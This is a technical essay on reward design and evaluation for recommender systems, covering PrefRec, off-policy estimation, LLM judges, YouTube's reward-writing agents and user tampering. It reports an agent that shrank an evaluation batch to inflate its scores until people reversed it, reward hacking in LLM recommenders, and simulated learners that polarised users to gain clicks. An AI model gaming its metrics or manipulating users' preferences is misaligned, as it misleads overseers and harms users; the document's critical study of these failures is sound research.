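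LOPE's weak point, shown in the last row, is that it needs a model of how items differ in their long-term effects. If that model captures only half of the difference, the new recommender still appears better than the old one. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* describes an earlier method based on a similar principle. In tests on two real datasets, a forecaster designed to tolerate an uninformative proxy beat one that relied entirely on the proxy.

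Saito and colleagues found that LOPE outperformed both older approaches in simulations, especially when the surrogate condition failed badly and the long-term outcome was noisy. On A/B test data from a music streaming platform, it also estimated the long-term results of real algorithms more accurately than the existing methods that don't require a long experiment. A designer can use the same estimate to train a policy as well as evaluate one.

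LOPE needs past long-term outcomes for the kinds of items the new policy will choose. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) addresses new policies whose actions are absent from the old data. LOPE also treats each recommendation as a single decision, whereas a new recommender keeps making different choices for months. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) extends the forecast to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that users with the same early history have the same expected future under the old and new policies. A change at Spotify that removed reminders only after the first month would violate that assumption, because listeners with identical first months would have different second months under the two policies.

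## Learning the reward from comparisons of user histories: PrefRec

The forecasts at Spotify and Netflix predict a number that somebody first had to define, such as listening days or a score for finishing a season. PrefRec only needs a person or a program to compare pairs of user histories and pick the better one in each. From many such choices, a neural network learns a reward for every recommendation. Xue and colleagues proposed this to get both consistency and density without writing a reward by hand.

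### From comparisons to a reward

The two histories in a pair may come from different users or from different periods of the same user's activity. If one user visits more and more often while the other gradually stops visiting, the choice is easy, and Xue and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could make it. Whoever compares the histories, whom they call the teacher, may also declare a tie.

A network r̂(s, a) gives a number to each step of a history, based on the user's state s and the recommendation a. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the sums of these numbers into the probability that the teacher prefers history 1 to history 0:

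P = exp(sum of r̂ over history 1) / [ exp(sum of r̂ over history 1) + exp(sum of r̂ over history 0) ].

Suppose the network gives the steps of history 1 rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and those of history 0 rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The sums are 1.1 and 0.3, so P = 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the teacher's choice. The loss is 0.37 if the teacher chose history 1 and 1.17 if history 0. In the second case, training raises the rewards in history 0 and lowers those in history 1.

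### Training a policy on stored data

The platform's logs contain states, recommendations and next states, but no rewards. PrefRec labels each logged step with r̂(s, a) and then, like RLUR, trains a critic and a policy.

The usual Bellman update would ask the critic to value whatever the new policy would do next. Often nobody has tried that action, so the critic would be guessing. PrefRec instead learns a separate function V(s) from logged actions only and trains Q towards r̂ + γV(s′). If V were the average value of the logged actions, it would describe the old recommender, so PrefRec aims higher, by minimising

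|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This is expectile regression. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions in a state. A higher τ gives more weight to actions worth more than V than to actions worth less, which raises V. For example, if the logged actions in a state are worth 1 and 3 equally often, V is 2 at τ = 0.5 and 2.8 at τ = 0.9.

The policy doesn't have the same protection. Training moves it towards the action with the highest Q-value, even if the logs contain nothing similar, so it can still exploit errors in Q.

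### The experiment

Xue and colleagues used several months of histories from about 100,000 users of a large short-video platform, covering more than 25 million recommendation requests. For the comparisons, they sampled 20,000 pairs of users with over 200 requests each and cut a segment of 100 requests from each history. They trained for three goals: session depth (requests per session), visit frequency, and a mixture of the two. The scores below are average engagement levels, on a scale from 0 to 5, for the 20% of users held out for testing.

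| Method | Depth | Visit frequency | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the logged recommender | 0.320 | 0.641 | 0.535 |
| IQL | 0.331 | 1.035 | 0.823 |
| TD3 | 0.350 | 0.971 | 0.642 |
| DDPG | 0.321 | 1.141 | 1.064 |
| PrefRec | 0.423 | 1.771 | 1.379 |

DDPG, like TD3, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and IQL is a method for stored data that also uses expectile regression. PrefRec's scores fell when τ was 0.5, when the policy started learning from an untrained reward network, and when the reward network stopped learning after its initial training. Xue and colleagues say continued training helps the reward follow shifts in people's preferences. But the teacher's rule never changed in this experiment, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps just the extra training.

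The other algorithms were apparently trained on the same learned reward as PrefRec. The paper describes them as running "under the framework of PrefRec" and blames their weak results on the lack of explicit rewards. The table therefore compares learning algorithms. It includes no recommender trained on a hand-written reward, although the argument for PrefRec is that such rewards fall short. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that cites PrefRec, warns that judging a reward by the policy it produces also measures the algorithm that trained the policy.

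### A script as the teacher

A script, rather than people, compared the histories in this study. It added up the engagement levels in each segment and chose the segment with the higher total. For depth, a session's level is its number of requests divided by the user's average, rounded down and capped at 5. For a user who averages 12 requests per session, a session of 30 gives 2.5, which rounds down to level 2, while a session of 11 gives level 0, the same as a session with a single request. For frequency, the level is the user's average gap between visits divided by the actual gap, again rounded down and capped.

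The test scores came from the same levels, so the experiment shows that PrefRec can learn a known engagement measure from comparisons. This is a reasonable first check of the method, but it doesn't show that the learned reward captures anything the measure leaves out, such as satisfaction.

A recommender that made people check the app in bursts would also do very well on this measure, which can score clustered visits higher than the same number of evenly spaced ones. Suppose two users each come back five times in 120 hours, an average gap of 24 hours. One comes back every 24 hours and gets level 1 each time. The other comes back after one hour four times and then stays away for 116 hours, which gives levels of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0. The second user's average is 4, four times the first user's.

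Human teachers might notice such a pattern. But if they saw only activity logs, they couldn't tell whether the user was enjoying herself either.

### How the credit gets divided

The loss depends only on the two sums, so P would still be 0.69 if the network gave all 1.1 of history 1's points to the first step and none to the others. The network learns how to divide the reward among steps by generalising, because the same network scores every step of every segment. If some kind of recommendation appears more often in the preferred segments, the network can fit the answers better by giving it a higher reward.

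The reward is dense in the sense that every step gets a number, but the evidence behind it is one answer for every 200 steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that under a Bradley–Terry model, comparisons are weaker feedback than the total rewards. In PrefRec's experiment, the script had both totals and passed on only which was higher. Training the network to predict the totals would have used more information.

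The network may also learn more about users than about recommendations. A state has 245 numbers, including how often the user likes videos, and a recommendation has only 8. If the state alone predicts most of the teacher's answers, the reward can be accurate but of little use for choosing what to show next.

The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward either. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both sums by 100 and doesn't change P, because every segment has 100 steps. If training treats the end of a session as the end of the process, adding a positive constant favours longer sessions and adding a negative one favours shorter sessions.

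### Scoring a policy that never ran

Xue and colleagues didn't test PrefRec on live users. They estimated its scores from stored sessions with normalised capped importance sampling. This method weights each logged session by w, the same ratio of new to old probability as in YouTube's off-policy correction. It caps the weights at some value c, so that a few sessions can't dominate, and divides by their sum:

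score = sum of [ min(w, c) × level ] / sum of min(w, c).

If a user's three sessions have levels 0, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, 1 and 4, capping the weights at 2 gives a score of (0 + 1 + 6)/3.5 = 2.0. Without the cap, the score would be 2.4.

The cap makes the estimate less noisy but can make the better policy look worse. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 10% of customers are registered and worth 10 each under the old policy and 12 under the new one. The other 90% are worth 1 each under both. The new policy is better, with an average value of 2.1 per customer compared with 1.9 for the old one. But if capping removes 30% of the weight of registered customers and none from the others, the estimate for the new policy is (0.07 × 12 + 0.9 × 1)/0.97 = 1.8, which is below the old policy's 1.9.

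Gilotte and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo also compared such estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests. The correlation was 0.24, with a margin of 0.18. A version that normalised separately for each context reached 0.49. In one of the tests, the cap had to be below 100 to keep the noise acceptable but above 10²³ to guarantee a small bias.

PrefRec's version normalises within each user before averaging, so it avoids the error in the customer example. However, it computes each ratio from few sessions. If a user has only one session, the weight cancels out and the user's score is the same for every policy.

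A more serious problem is that the formula printed in the paper uses the new policy's probability as the weight, without dividing by the old policy's. Suppose a user had one session of 6 requests and one of 18, which gives levels 0 and 1, and the old recommender chose every logged action with probability 0.5. Scoring the old recommender on its own data should return the observed average of 0.5. Without the division, the weights are 0.5⁶ and 0.5¹⁸, so the short session counts 4,096 times as much as the long one and the score is close to 0. PrefRec's actions are points in a continuous space, where probability densities can exceed 1. With a density of 2 per action, the long session would count 4,096 times as much as the short one, and the score would be close to 1.

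The code may do the division even though the formula doesn't. If the code doesn't either, the scores partly reflect how sharply each policy concentrates its probability. The size of the gains is another reason for caution. PrefRec's frequency score is 2.8 times that of imitation, which should roughly reproduce the old recommender. In Kuaishou's live test, RLUR raised app openings by 0.45%. The measures differ, but I would not read PrefRec's scores as a forecast of what users would do.

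### Whether the data contain long-term effects

An offline test can also fail because the data contains no long-term effects to learn. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, checked this for four public datasets of film ratings. They built a simulator for each dataset and let recommenders choose 40 films in a row for each simulated user. One recommender was greedy, always choosing the film with the highest predicted rating, as a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 would.

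| Dataset | Greedy, average rating | Best reinforcement learner | Greedy as a share of planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.116 | 5.079 | 99.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.680 | 4.689 | 98.4% |
| MovieLens-20M | 4.536 | 4.483 | 99.8% |
| Netflix | 4.689 | 4.655 | 99.7% |

The greedy recommender did best on three datasets and nearly tied on the fourth. The reinforcement learners did gradually worse as Lee and colleagues raised γ from 0 towards 0.99. The last column compares greedy choice with beam search, which tries many sequences in the simulator and keeps the ten most promising at each step. Planning ahead with beam search gained at most 1.6%.

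Beam search can miss the best sequence, so the true gain from planning could be larger. The simulators also predict only ratings, so simulated users can't get bored and leave. Lee and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a dataset of immediate ratings is a poor test of long-term methods. *RL4RS* (2021) ran a similar check over five steps and found that greedy choice was nearly optimal on traditional datasets but not on its own dataset.

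PrefRec's data do record return visits, so this objection doesn't directly apply. Still, Lee and colleagues recommend always including a greedy baseline, and comparing PrefRec with a γ = 0 version would have shown how much of its score came from looking ahead.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour alone

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, needs no teacher. It searches for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour a good choice.

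Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, learned a reward function from 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum, where visitors could choose among objects on eight topics. They assumed that the visitor earns the reward and that it is a weighted sum of features such as the topic and the time spent. Food had the largest weight for both adults (1.36) and children (1.50). Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children, and death had 0.13 and 0.65. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation*, also extracted a recommender's reward from user behaviour, using neural networks.

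The problem with learning a reward from demonstrations is that it assumes people's behaviour reveals what is good for them. In robotics, the demonstrations come from an expert, such as a skilled driver, but *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that expert demonstrations are hard to obtain for recommendation. A method that treated ordinary Twitter use as expert behaviour would infer that users value the angry posts they reply to. Comparisons have an advantage because a teacher can mark one history as worse than another, even if both are typical.

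### Learned rewards for language-model recommenders

Many recommenders built since 2025 use a language model to generate the next item directly. Teams often train them with GRPO, which samples several items for the same user and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The simplest reward is 1 if the item is the one the user chose next and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, so teams have tried to replace it with scores from a conventional recommendation model.

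*MiniOneRec* (2025) reports that such a reward kept rising while recommendations became less accurate. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) notes that a separately trained ranking model scores unfamiliar recommendations unreliably, so training can raise the reward without improving the recommendations. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) traces the problem to the part of the score that doesn't depend on the user. If a model gives some product a high score for everyone, the recommender can raise its reward by recommending that product to everyone. On a dataset of beauty products, the trained recommender's top choices covered 482 to 776 different items, depending on the learning rate, compared with 793 to 878 when it was trained with a random reward. On sports products, they covered 133 to 337 items, compared with 356 to 460 with a random reward.

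One possible remedy is to subtract each item's average score across users from its score for the individual user. Suppose a bestseller scores 0.70 for one user and 0.65 on average, while a niche product scores 0.60 for her and 0.20 on average. The bestseller has the higher raw score, but after subtraction the niche product scores 0.40 and the bestseller 0.05.

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Yao and Zou, 2026), a study at the retailer JD.com, found that a learned reward helps most when the recommender is uncertain and the scoring model can tell the right item from the alternatives. In other cases the reward did little or caused harm, so their method adjusts how much it uses the reward for each example. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) learns from noisy comparisons of clicks. Its reward model outputs a range of plausible scores so that training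 can favour suggestions with a high score and low uncertainty.

Like the reward for a PrefRec segment, the reward for a whole list has to be divided among its parts. *FlexRec* (Pan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this by swapping items. An item's reward is the average loss in the list's score when it trades places with each item below it. Suppose a user wants the first and third items in a list of three, and the positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The list scores 1.5. Swapping the first item with the second lowers the score by 0.37, and swapping it with the third changes nothing, so the first item's reward is about 0.18. Swapping the second item with the third raises the score by 0.13, so the second item's reward is −0.13. This method requires recalculating the score after each swap, which is possible for a list but not for a user's next hundred requests, because nobody knows how they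 would have gone with one video changed.

Some methods add written feedback to the numerical reward. Recommending a finance book to a fantasy reader and recommending a fantasy book she has already read can both score zero, but the two mistakes need different corrections. In *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the user and writes a short review of each suggestion, which the recommender uses to try again. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses written critiques of past sessions to choose categories of content. In both systems, the text makes good recommendations easier to find, but the numerical reward still defines what counts as good. That reward is a match with the next recorded item in the first system and simulated clicks or ratings in the second.

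### Language models as judges

A language model could also judge the recommendations in place of the teacher. Before a recommender serves any users, *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) has a language model judge which items a user would prefer and uses those judgements as the reward.

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested such judgements against the ratings 47 people gave to podcast episodes that two recommenders had picked for them. Language-model judges identified 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with a person's tastes. This may be good enough to compare two finished recommenders, but it is less reassuring for a reward, because a policy trained to score well may learn to recommend the clashing episodes that the judge misses.

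*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) similarly treats high scores from a judge as necessary but not sufficient for the short texts that explain a recommendation to help users. The team therefore also ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Compared with no explanations, explanations that met the judge's standard raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions with a successful play by 0.3%. No group saw explanations the judge had rejected, so the test doesn't show whether explanations with higher scores are more useful.

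Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, found a more basic weakness at Netflix. They gave a capable language model a member's viewing history and a row of recommended titles, and asked it to argue both that she would play something and that she would skip the row. Of 1,246 such pairs of arguments, 960 had no factual errors and made a sound case for each conclusion. For example, a member's recent viewing might point to light comedies and her longer history to intense dramas, and the facts about her don't settle which should count for more.

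Ziabari and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a simple prediction of whether a member would play or skip. It answered "play" three times as often as "skip", although the two outcomes were equally common. When they asked whether the member would skip instead of whether she would play, the ratio rose to 20. They then trained the model on pairs of arguments, marking as correct the one that matched what the member did. This removed most of the bias and raised macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, by 32%, to the level of Netflix's existing evaluator. But because the training taught the model to predict plays, using it as a reward would still reward engagement, with a written explanation added.

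## Language models that write the reward function: YouTube

PrefRec's learned reward is a neural network, so engineers can't easily tell what it rewards. A language model can instead write the reward as a few lines of code. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes how Google did this at YouTube with agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can call other software. The agents use Gemini 2.5 Pro to study user logs, propose changes to the recommender, train the changed versions and test them on live users.

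### A search around the training

The paper separates two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary reinforcement learning. YouTube's ranker learns a value function Q, and training looks for the network parameters θ with the smallest prediction error:

θ*(Φ) = the θ with the lowest training loss under configuration Φ.

The configuration Φ includes the reward formula, the network's architecture and the optimiser, which is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The outer problem is to choose Φ:

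Φ* = the Φ for which M(θ*(Φ)) is highest.

M stands for the business metrics that Google measures once the trained ranker serves real users. Limits such as training cost restrict the choice.

Density matters in the inner problem because the ranker has to learn from the reward. In the outer problem, a reward is good if a ranker trained on it raises M, so consistency matters there, but measuring M takes a slow live experiment. Engineers usually handle the outer problem themselves, for example by screening early behaviours, as Google and Pinterest did.

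### A fast agent, a slow agent and a journal

Live traffic is scarce, so Google divides the search between two agents. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose configurations, start training jobs or score candidates on recorded data. Once a day, the online agent ranks all candidates, starts live experiments for the best ones and stops experiments that have fallen out of the top group. Both agents read a shared journal of past configurations with their offline scores and any live results. The offline agent can therefore try something else when a type of change has scored well offline but failed with users.

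The offline agent queries the logs to find new rewards. In the paper's example, it compares the watch time of shared videos with that of other videos and hypothesizes that shared videos yield more watch time. It then edits the reward code. Google has it write only the changes to the existing file, because it often dropped necessary settings when it wrote out the whole file. Google also prompts it to balance "exploration, exploitation, and innovation". Without this instruction, the agent made tiny adjustments, such as moving a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11.

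Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live results. The online agent's prompt contains guardrails, such as an instruction to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. A language model may misapply such an instruction, so the final review is important. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system at Kuaishou that adds a check on the live results. The check blocks a launch that severely harms a guardrail metric and refers one that causes moderate harm to a person for review.

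### Why training loss can't compare two rewards

When the offline agent changes the optimiser or the architecture, it can compare versions by their loss, because they all predict the same rewards. If it changes the reward function, the versions predict different rewards, so it can't compare them by their loss.

Suppose a user clicks on a video with probability 0.2 and half of those who click are satisfied. One reward gives 1 point for a click. Another gives 1 point for a click and 1 more for satisfaction. Even a model using these exact probabilities would have an average squared error of 0.16 on the first reward and 0.41 on the second. The first reward has the lower error only because it is easier to predict.

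An agent that could edit the reward and was judged by the loss could easily lower the loss without improving the ranker. Halving every reward would cut the squared error to a quarter without changing which policy is best. Setting every reward to zero would bring the error to zero, but the ranker would learn nothing.

YouTube's agent therefore trains a ranker on each new reward and checks how well the ranker's predictions correlate with a fixed outcome, such as whether the user watched for a long time. The outcome can also be retention or repeat consumption.

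This makes rewards comparable, but it favours rewards that correlate with the chosen outcome. If the outcome is a long watch, a reward for long watches will tend to score well, while one that also counts survey answers may score lower because some short videos satisfy people. Like the forecasts at Spotify and Netflix, the correlation also depends on what earlier recommenders showed.

### The factor that the agent added

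The old reward had the form (A + B) × C. The agent changed it to

N × (A + B) × C.

Google doesn't disclose what A, B and C measure. It describes the new signal as indicating whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The published code omits the names and constants but shows the form of the new factor:

N = max( floor, 1 − max(0, x)/k ).

If k is positive, N is a discount. It equals 1 when x is zero or missing and falls towards the floor as x grows, so x probably measures some kind of inactivity.

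For example, x might be the number of minutes since the user last touched the screen, with k = 60 and a floor of 0.2. A video that plays automatically 45 minutes after the last touch would have N = 0.25, so a score of 8 points under the old formula would become 2. A video the user had just picked would keep its 8 points.

On this reading, the agent corrected an inconsistency, since the old reward gave full credit to videos that might have been playing with nobody there. The reward stays dense because each video still gets a number. But the correction could be wrong for someone who enjoys listening to a concert while cooking.

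Separately, the agents tuned four parameters of the existing reward, using only live experiments and no offline score. They found good values in two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months without improving both main metrics at once.

### The live results

The table gives the effects of both reward changes on YouTube's video watch page, with 95% confidence intervals. It also includes two of the agents' other changes for comparison.

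| Change | Site-wide metric | Watch-page metric |
|---|---|---|
| New reward factor | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Four reward parameters | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Refined activation functions | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |

In the last row, the watch page improved without any detectable improvement across the whole site, so the site-wide metric is more important. Both reward changes raised the site-wide metric, but by no more than the new optimiser did with the reward unchanged.

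The reward changes' watch-page gains are at least five standard errors from zero, too far to be chance. The site-wide gains are only about three standard errors from zero, so the number of candidates tried matters more for them. Google says the agents produce around a hundred experiments a week, compared with between one and ten for engineers. Running more experiments makes false positives more likely, as repeated revision does at Netflix. Real improvements picked from many candidates also tend to look larger than they are.

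Google also compared the agents' changes with the engineers' launches on the same surface over the previous six months. On average, the agents' changes beat 64% of those launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. These averages include changes to the optimiser and architecture, so they don't measure the reward-writing separately.

The paper's ablation tests, which replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with a smaller model or withheld the journal, covered only the search for optimisers, so they don't show how much of the reward improvement came from the model's reasoning and how much from trying many ideas. Language-model costs for the search were low, at about $20,000 over six months.

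### Consistent with what?

The live tests are good evidence that the new reward agrees better with Google's metrics than the old one. The paper doesn't name those metrics. It calls them business metrics in some places and treats them as a measure of long-term user satisfaction in others. If the site-wide metric is something like total watch time, a rise of 0.05% is weak evidence that users are more satisfied.

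The time horizon is also uncertain. The agents tuned the four parameters in two weeks, so any live results that guided them covered two weeks at most. According to an estimate from Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, two weeks would show less than half of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily users.

The agent's hypotheses start from correlations in logs, which have the same weaknesses as any surrogate. For example, keen users may both share and watch more, in which case rewarding shares would not increase watch time.

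Kuaishou's agents tested a very similar idea on live users. They changed a ranking score, not a training reward, but the formula was of the same kind:

score = B × (1 + βP),

where B is the existing score and P measures sharing, saving and replaying. As *AgentX* reports, total watch time rose by 0.021%, which was not statistically reliable, and the number of active devices moved down by 0.023%. The evaluation agent suggested that bait also attracts shares and replays. The next version counted P only above a threshold, varied β with how active the user was, and replaced B with a score aimed at watch time. Watch time then rose by 0.071%. Since the agents made all three changes together, and one of them aimed directly at the metric, the result doesn't show that sharing and saving were useful signals.

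### Faster search and flawed scores

A faster search can try more candidates, so it relies more heavily on the score used to choose among them. Suppose the offline score and the live effect are normally distributed, measured in standard deviations, and have a correlation of 0.3. The best of 10 candidates by offline score will average 1.5 offline and 0.46 live. The best of 100 will average 2.5 offline and 0.75 live. Trying more candidates still improves the live effect, but the offline score overstates it by more.

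That calculation assumes that the errors in the score are random. An agent can also raise the score by making it a worse measure of the model. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Google, where a model learns to pick the right item from a batch in which the other items serve as wrong answers. The agent cut the batch from about 8,000 items to 1,000. With fewer wrong answers, random guessing would put the right item in the top 50 about 5% of the time instead of 0.6%. The metrics rose although the model was no better, and people reversed the change once they noticed.

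The same system also changed the training reward. Its largest offline gain came from giving more weight to items that users watched for longer. A later version weighted items by the square root of watch time, so a 16-minute view counted four times as much as a one-minute view. With this and other changes, the final model produced a 3.77% increase in a live metric called "user satisfaction", which Pan and colleagues don't define.

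Meta's engineers had to replace their agents' offline score, which measured how well a search model predicted clicks (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026, *MLE Agents*). The score gave too much weight to easy cases, in which people were looking for a particular destination, and improvements in it often failed to carry over to live users. The engineers changed the score to 30% click prediction and 70% prediction of later actions, because predicting later actions had tracked live results better in earlier experiments.

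Google's main protection against these problems is the online agent, which tests candidates on users before engineers decide whether to launch them. *AgentX* also argues for treating live A/B results as the authority, since a change can improve an internal score while harming users' long-term experience. Its own results support this, since only five of the 22 new model designs that went to live tests after offline screening had a positive result.

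Live validation can reveal a bad offline score but not a bad live metric. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no offline score. Its agents tune the weights that combine predictions in Google Discover, a content feed, by running live tests, which people review before they start. In the ranking stage, two unnamed engagement metrics rose by 0.62% and 0.19%. Dropping the offline score removes one proxy, but the agents now optimise the live metrics directly and can exploit any flaw in them.

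At Meta, the model that the agents produced with the new score raised the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of 0.15 percentage points. This increase could include repeat searches by people whose first search failed, although later engagement also moved in a positive direction. The new model also made results appear more slowly, and the agents' score did not include this delay.

### When a simulator can check success

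*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar search in robotics, where a simulator can measure success as soon as training ends. GPT-4 wrote reward code for 29 simulated tasks. In each round, it wrote 16 rewards, the system trained a robot on each, and a fitness function scored the results. GPT-4 then received a record of how the parts of the best reward had changed during training and used it to write the next 16. On 20 of the tasks, the fitness function recorded only success or failure. The final rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

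In this setting, the fitness function defines the goal, and the written reward only has to make that goal easier to learn. The system can check any reward for consistency by training a robot on it. Ma and colleagues tested 400 candidate rewards per task, over five runs of five rounds each. If each live test lasted two weeks, the same search would take a recommender team at least ten weeks, even with 80 tests running at once. YouTube therefore needs an offline score to reduce the number of candidates before live testing. *RF-Agent* (2026), a later method, arranges the candidate rewards in a tree so that the language model can make more use of earlier attempts.

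Even in a simulator, the fitness function may not capture what people want. Ma and colleagues also had a person guide the reward for a running humanoid robot through written comments. The resulting robot ran slightly slower than the one trained on the best automatically chosen reward, but its gait was safer and steadier, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

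## Rewards that pay for changing the user

Even when a reward arrives after every item and accurately predicts return visits, a recommender may get most of it by changing its users. People's tastes respond to what they watch, and some tastes are easier to serve because more content exists for them or they lead to more reliable clicks. A system that maximises cumulative reward can therefore get more reward by moving people towards those tastes.

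In a Markov decision process, the user's preferences are part of the state, even if the system can't observe them. Training a policy to maximize clicks over many steps therefore rewards it for changing those preferences in ways that lead to more clicks later, while training it to maximize only the immediate reward does not.

In an invented example, a system recommends two items to a user who clicks on 40% of documentaries and 30% of outrage clips. Documentaries leave her tastes unchanged, but one outrage clip raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 60%.

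| Plan | Expected clicks | Expected clicks by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two outrage clips | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |

The one-step policy shows two documentaries, because 0.40 is more than 0.30 each time. The planning policy shows two clips if γ is above 0.5, because 0.30 + 0.60γ is then more than 0.40 + 0.40γ. The arithmetic would be the same if the clips were opera recordings, and she might be glad to have acquired that taste, so the numbers alone aren't enough to conclude that this is bad.

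### A simulated learner that polarised its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this problem causally. User tampering is learnable if a recommendation can affect the user's opinions or tastes and the system can increase its later reward that way. A policy exploits user tampering if, in some state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The planning policy above exploits user tampering because it would show documentaries in that world.

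The definition is broad enough to include the electronics shop that suggests a camera because camera buyers later want accessories, if wanting accessories counts as a preference. It identifies influence that increases the reward, but someone still has to judge whether that influence is harmful.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learner would find such a strategy by simulating a news recommender with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing source. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five users and receives a reward of 1 per click. The users are a strongly left-wing user, a moderately left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds.

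Whenever a left-wing user is shown a right-wing item, her chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't rise above 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing items in the corresponding way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

The learner used Q-learning with γ = 0.999. It saw only how many items it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. With left-wing users, its policy had three phases:

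- in the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's leaning;
- in the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing items, although she rarely clicked on them;
- in the second half, it mostly showed left-wing items, which she now clicked on more often.

The learner did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist mostly centrist items, because nothing it showed him could change his preferences. It used the same strategies with four users who were not part of its training.

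An example with an invented polarisation factor of 1.1 shows why this increases clicks. If a recommender shows the strongly left-wing user only left-wing items, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it shows her seven right-wing items first, her chance of clicking on left-wing items reaches the limit of 0.75, and the expected number of clicks is 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommends at random for the first ten items and then keeps to the source with the best click rate so far. It earned a similar total reward, which they take as a sign that safer policies can do about as well. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because about three of the ten random items come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also accidentally polarises users and benefits from it later.

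Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that user tampering is an inevitable risk when a system is rewarded for engagement and can learn how its recommendations affect later engagement. They urge "significant caution" in deploying such recommenders on media platforms until workable protections exist. Their simulation supports a narrower claim, that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use a way to raise its reward by changing people's opinions if one exists. They built such a way into the simulation, and they acknowledge that the results are little guide to how tampering would look on a real platform.

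### Estimating and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a policy for such effects before deploying it. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u and an item as a vector x, and model the item's value to the user as xᵀu. A neural network estimates the user's next preferences from her past recommendations and choices. They then predict her next choice from those preferences, assuming that people choose higher-value items more often. They train the network by comparing the predicted choice with her actual one.

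The designer can then simulate a policy that has never run. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new policy recommends items, and the choice model picks one. The network then adds that item to her history and updates its estimate. Repeating this many times shows how the policy would change her preferences.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They list a few "safe shifts" and penalise departures from them. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that picks at random, which they call the natural shift. The penalised objective is

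engagement + ν₁ × (value of the chosen items by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value by natural preferences).

In the documentary example, with ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0, two documentaries score 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 and two clips score 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. The penalty switches the planner's choice from clips to documentaries for any ν₁ above 0.5.

The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, starting around 130°. Users shift their preferences towards ones they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80° and 270° also choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The table gives the cumulative value of the chosen items when the learner could train directly on the simulated users, with ν₁ = ν₂ = 1 in the penalised versions.

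| Policy | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
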